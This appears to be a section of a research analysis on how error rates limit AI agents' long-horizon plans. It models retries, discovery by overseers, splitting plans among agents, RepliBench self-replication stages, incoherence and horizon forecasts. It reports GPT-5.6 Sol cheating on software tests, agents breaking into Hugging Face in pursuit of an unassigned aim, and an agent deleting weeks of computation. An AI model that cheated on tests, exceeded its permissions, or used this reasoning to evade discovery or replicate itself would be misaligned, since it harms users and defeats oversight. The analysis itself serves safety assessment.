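Ramez Naam had calculated much shorter horizons for work inside AI companies than METR found on its tasks. He read OpenAI's September chart of success rates as flat from January to July, while OpenAI described general improvement over that period. OpenAI's success rates rose between March and October, which favours the company's description.

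### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested frontier agents on work with no answer key. They gave the agents the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

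The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. If small errors had accumulated until the agents could no longer function, the engineering should have failed too. The agents could run their code to check whether it worked, but they had no way to test on the second day whether an experiment would answer the research question.

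An agent that chooses an unsuitable approach at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still produce a worthless paper. One could describe this as compounding error, because a single unnoticed mistake spoils all the work that follows, as in the worst case of Ross and Bagnell's bound. But the number of steps has little to do with it, since the same choice would ruin a one-day project.

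Two papers are a small sample, and the graders were not neutral, since authors who have spent months on a question may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But they know the problem far better than most reviewers would, and Kirgis and colleagues chose them because ordinary peer review is overstretched and inconsistent. The evaluation was independent of the companies that built the models, and its researchers came from Princeton, AISI and several other institutions.

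A further experiment could test whether the agents failed because they chose a poor approach or because they could not sustain the work. Researchers could give some agents the original authors' approach at the start, let others find their own, and allow both groups the same six days. If the agents given the approach produced papers that the authors accepted, the obstacle would be the choice of approach. If they also failed, researchers could next examine how the agents interpreted their results.

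## How reliable each step must be for long-horizon harm

Errors compound over a harmful plan that takes weeks of work, as they do over any other long task, so an agent that keeps making unrecoverable errors is unlikely to complete it. How much protection this gives depends on what happens after a failure, and some harms don't require a long plan.

### The error rate a plan can tolerate

Suppose that a plan has n steps and that someone wants it to succeed with probability s. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to s and solving for e gives the highest rate of unrecoverable errors that the plan can tolerate:

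e = 1 − s^(1/n), or about −ln(s)/n when e is small

The table's last column gives the total error rate that would still allow a 50% chance of success if the agent repaired 90% of its errors before they did damage.

| Steps in the plan | Unrecoverable errors per step, for a 50% chance | For a 5% chance | All errors per step, for a 50% chance with 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.1% | 8.9% | 21% |
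| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007% | 0.0003% | 0.0007% |

In July, the leading US models already had implied error rates of 1.1% to 1.6% per step on AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. To succeed more than half the time, a plan of a million steps needs fewer than one unrecoverable error per 1.4 million steps. MAKER completed about a million moves of a puzzle, but its prompts explained how to solve it.

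Accepting a 5% chance of success instead of 50% multiplies the tolerable per-step error rate by only about 4.3, because that rate depends on the logarithm of the success probability s. Even accepting a one-in-a-million chance instead of 50% multiplies it by only about 20.

Recovering from errors can relax the per-step reliability requirement much more than accepting a lower chance of success. Repairing 77% of errors relaxes it as much as accepting a 5% chance of success does, and repairing 99% allows 100 times as many errors.

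### Repeated attempts

Someone who needs only one success can run the same plan many times. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Fourteen attempts give slightly better than even odds.

A plan that usually fails can still be dangerous if an agent can retry it, but retries do not make much longer plans possible. Doubling a plan's length squares its success rate, so a 5% rate falls to 0.25%, and the agent needs 277 attempts instead of 14 for even odds of succeeding at least once. At those same odds, an agent with a thousand attempts can tolerate only about 10 times as many unrecoverable errors per step as an agent with one attempt, and an agent with a million attempts can tolerate about 20 times as many.

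Attempts by the same model are also unlikely to be independent. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Suppose a model always fails at nine in ten plans of a certain kind and succeeds half the time at the tenth. Its average success rate is 5%, but if it tries a randomly chosen plan 20 times, it has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The average alone does not distinguish this model from one whose attempts are independent, which would have a 64% chance.

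### Attempts that someone may discover

Suppose that someone discovers each failed attempt with probability d and then stops all further attempts. If nobody discovers the failure, the agent tries again, as often as it likes. Let P be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and S the chance that the agent ever succeeds. The agent either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and is back where it started, so

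S = P + (1 − P)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = P / (P + d(1 − P))

| Success rate of one attempt (P) | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

Without discovery, unlimited attempts would eventually succeed at any of these rates. With discovery, the agent needs P to be at least d/(1 + d) for even odds of success, which is 9.1% when d is 10%. For a plan of 1,000 steps, that allows an error rate of up to 0.24% per step, about 3.5 times the rate allowed for even odds on a single attempt. A modest chance of discovery therefore removes most of the benefit of unlimited retries.

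Oversight can also end a run over an error that the agent could have repaired. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and can repair 99% of those errors. If nobody interferes, it completes 1,000 steps 90% of the time. If an overseer notices one in ten of the repairable errors and stops the run, the same agent's success rate falls to 34%, and if the overseer notices half of them, it falls to 0.6%.

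The model of discovery is crude. Stopping one operator does not stop others who run copies of the same agent, and a defender who finds a failed attempt may also fix the weakness it relied on. A more capable agent could also have both a higher P and a lower d. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, because people would probably catch more serious problems too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

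### Harms with different structures

The calculations so far are for a harm that requires one exact sequence of steps. The table compares it with three other kinds of harm, at unrecoverable error rates of 1% and 0.5% per step.

| Kind of harm | What the numbers measure | 1% error rate | 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact sequence | Chance of completing 500 steps | 0.7% | 8% |
| Many routes to one end | Chance of completing 20 stages of 25 steps, with three independent routes through each stage | 80% | 97% |
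| Many small, separate harms | Successes in 10,000 separate jobs of 25 steps | about 7,800 | about 8,800 |
| Accidents | Accidents in a million steps, if one error in 100 does harm | 100 | 50 |

Error strongly protects against a harm that requires an exact sequence of steps. Halving the error rate makes such a harm about 12 times as likely, but still improbable. The protection is much weaker when several routes lead to the same harm, even though each route is still 500 steps long, because an agent that can tell when one route has failed can try another.

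When harm adds up from many small acts, errors reduce the total but do not prevent it. An agent that sends fraudulent messages does not need any particular message to work. Even if nine in ten failed, a campaign of 10,000 would produce 1,000 successes. The exponential decay hardly matters here because the agent does not need to complete a long plan.

Accidents are different because the errors themselves cause the harm. An agent that has gone off course may be unable to reach its goal, but it usually still has the tools and permissions to do damage. For example, one agent deleted weeks of someone's computation while building a software project, though it had no harmful plan.

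LeCun has warned about agents of this kind, saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His 2023 formula does not lessen this concern, because the more likely an agent is to leave the correct path, the more often it acts in situations that nobody planned for.

Better agents should have fewer accidents per step, but people may respond by giving them more work. If halving the error rate led people to use agents for four times as many steps, the number of accidents in the table would double from 100 to 200. More reliable agents may also get broader permissions, which would make each accident worse.

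### Self-replication as a chain of required parts

An AI system that copied itself to other computers without permission could be hard to shut down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that cover simplified versions of the steps required. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and keep its access to them.

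The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and maintain access.

An agent that averages 60% across the stages of a chain can have a much lower chance of completing the whole chain. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. If its chances were 95%, 95%, 40% and 10%, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only 3.6% of the time. These numbers are illustrations, not AISI's results. For a given average, uneven chances always give a lower product than equal ones, so the weakest stage deserves the most attention.

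The agent might be able to retry one stage without repeating the others, which would raise its chances of success. But in the real world it would also have to stay undetected throughout. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself outside the tests, or that it would try to. The institute had found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. Its results stop in 2025, before the large gains on long tasks in 2026, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

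The chain of required steps protects mainly against the first successful copy, because after that an error that disabled one copy would no longer end the whole effort. If each copy made more than one further copy on average before someone shut it down, the copies could keep spreading even though most of them failed. They would eventually die out if that average were below one.

### Failure without a consistent aim

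An agent can fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or by doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error was of each kind. They usually had a model attempt the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has only bias, while one that keeps changing its answer has a lot of variance. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

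Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 models all became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer. On coding tasks, the Claude and OpenAI models became more incoherent as they took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though the two groups had similar average scores.

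Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note that randomness accumulates over a run unless something corrects it, and that actions in the real world are often irreversible.

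Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.12 has an incoherence of 60%. If a successor reduced these to 0.01 and 0.04, its incoherence would rise to 80%, even though both kinds of error had fallen. Later models could therefore be more incoherent without having more accidents.

Across the coding tests, error-incoherence is also the chance that a fresh attempt passes a test that an earlier attempt failed. If a model passes a single test with probability q, its average error is 1 − q and its variance is q(1 − q), so variance divided by average error is q. A high value is less reassuring here because it means that retries work well. Random failure could stop a harmful plan that allows only one attempt, but it gives little protection if an agent can keep trying unnoticed.

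Hägele and colleagues similarly found that when they averaged answers from the same model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. They note that an agent can rarely do this with actions in the world, because it cannot reset the world between attempts.

Their tasks had clear targets, and they believe that none meaningfully rewarded the wrong goal. If training did reward the wrong goal, they expect the resulting consistent errors would make up most of the total error as models improved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days pursuing an aim nobody had given them, so incoherence is not a dependable safeguard.

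### Unreliability as a safeguard

Hägele and colleagues argue only that incoherence makes one danger less likely, not that it makes agents safe. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator, makes a broader economic case that unreliability restrains dangerous agents. Someone has to pay for the computing power a dangerous agent uses, including on failed attempts. The agent's cost per success therefore grows faster than the length of the task, while the cost of human work grows only in proportion to length.

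The calculator's default agent has a 5-hour horizon and takes 80 actions, at $0.22 each, for every hour of human work, so one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $704. With a Weibull curve and k = 0.7, the agent succeeds 5.1% of the time, so one success costs about $13,700 on average. A person paid $150 an hour would cost $6,000 for the same task.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above those budgets people were cheaper. This supports the idea that agents lose their cost advantage on larger jobs, but it covers only one task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

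The economic argument is weaker for deliberate harm than for business. A company can hire a person when an agent is too expensive, but someone planning a crime may not find a willing expert at any price, so they might consider $13,700 cheap.

The analysis behind the calculator does not cover deliberate misuse. In that analysis, unreliability gives safety researchers some years to prepare, but unreliable agents could become more dangerous if computing became very cheap. Companies might then let agents retry on their own instead of paying people to check them, and more harmful side effects would go unnoticed. LeCun's warning goes further, because he treats the lack of foresight as a danger in itself. The two views are compatible, since the economic argument concerns long plans and LeCun's warning applies to a single action.

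### When month-long plans might succeed

By the same analysis, agents will have a 50% chance of completing a month-long plan, or 160 hours of human work, in January 2029. This forecast is based on a 50% horizon of 5 hours in February 2026 and an assumed doubling time of seven months. The horizon must double five times to reach 160 hours, which takes 35 months.

The analysis treats k, which sets how quickly the hazard falls, as the most important number to watch. The value of k affects when a month-long plan would reach lower chances of success, but not the January 2029 date, because an agent always has a 50% chance at its 50% horizon. With k at 0.7, the plan would have a 10% chance in July 2027 and a 25% chance in March 2028. With k at the human value of 0.37, it would already have had a 10% chance in April 2026.

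The 5-hour starting point matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives as 4 hours and 49 minutes. The starting point was soon out of date, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out that same February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, though that estimate is very uncertain.

Faisal reported that by November, leading models could finish tasks about a work week long, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The analysis had projected that the horizon would not reach 40 hours until November 2027. The table shows how the date changes with the starting point and the doubling time. Its last row uses the success rates OpenAI reported in October for its own research tasks, which suggest a 50% horizon of about two hours.

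| Starting horizon | Even odds on 160 hours, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, February 2026 | January 2029 | August 2027 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| About 2 hours on OpenAI's tasks, October 2026 | June 2030 | September 2028 |

The date would move at least a year earlier using METR's newer measurements, and anywhere from slightly earlier to more than a year later using OpenAI's tasks. The original forecast may therefore be roughly right for messy work, even though its starting point was too low for METR's tasks. In 2025, METR itself projected that AI would reach a 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025).

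OpenAI's tasks are probably the better guide to harmful plans, because real plans also involve unclear instructions and unexpected problems. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. A harmful plan would be even harder to carry out if someone were trying to stop it.

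How fast the horizon will grow is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. But he notes that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings.

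Some measurements are too uncertain to show when agents reach the 160-hour mark. The Decoder reported that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. The upper figure would mean that agents had already passed the mark, but METR did not consider either figure reliable.

### Splitting a plan among agents

According to the analysis, several agents cannot get around the limit by dividing a plan among themselves. With a 40-hour horizon and k = 0.7, one agent completes a 160-hour plan 16% of the time. If ten such agents each take a 16-hour piece, each succeeds 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time. The proposed explanation is that the hazard is highest at the start of a run, and each new agent starts a new run.

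This works only if the hazard falls during a run. If the falling curve instead comes from a mix of easy and hard tasks, a fresh agent on an easy plan faces no extra risk at the start. With the same half-and-half mix as before (half-lives of 60 and 4 hours), one agent completes a 160-hour plan about 8% of the time on average. Ten agents each doing 16 hours of the same plan also complete it about 8% of the time, because the pieces of an easy plan are all easy. Multiplying the average success rates of ten 16-hour tasks would wrongly predict 0.03%.

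The comparison also leaves out checkpoints between pieces. If each piece is checked and retried separately, ten pieces take about 14 attempts, or 230 hours of work, even on the analysis's own curve. Repeating the whole plan until it succeeds takes about six attempts and up to 1,000 hours. The analysis accepts that a chain of short jobs with retries can almost always finish, but treats this as trade between independent agents rather than as one plan. The calculation doesn't rule out a single person or agent directing the whole chain.

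The comparison is closer when failed attempts can be discovered. The next table assumes that, after each failed attempt, there is a probability d that someone discovers it and stops the whole effort. Otherwise, the agents retry until they succeed.

| Hazard during a run | d | Whole plan, retried | Ten pieces, each retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.7) | 10% | 66% | 65% |
| Falling (k = 0.7) | 50% | 28% | 14% |
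| Constant | 10% | 40% | 73% |
| Constant | 50% | 12% | 23% |

Splitting the plan nearly doubles the chance of success at both d = 10% and d = 50% if the hazard is constant, but if the hazard falls, splitting does not help at 10% and lowers the chance of success at 50%. We cannot tell from METR's success rates which assumption about the hazard is closer to the truth.
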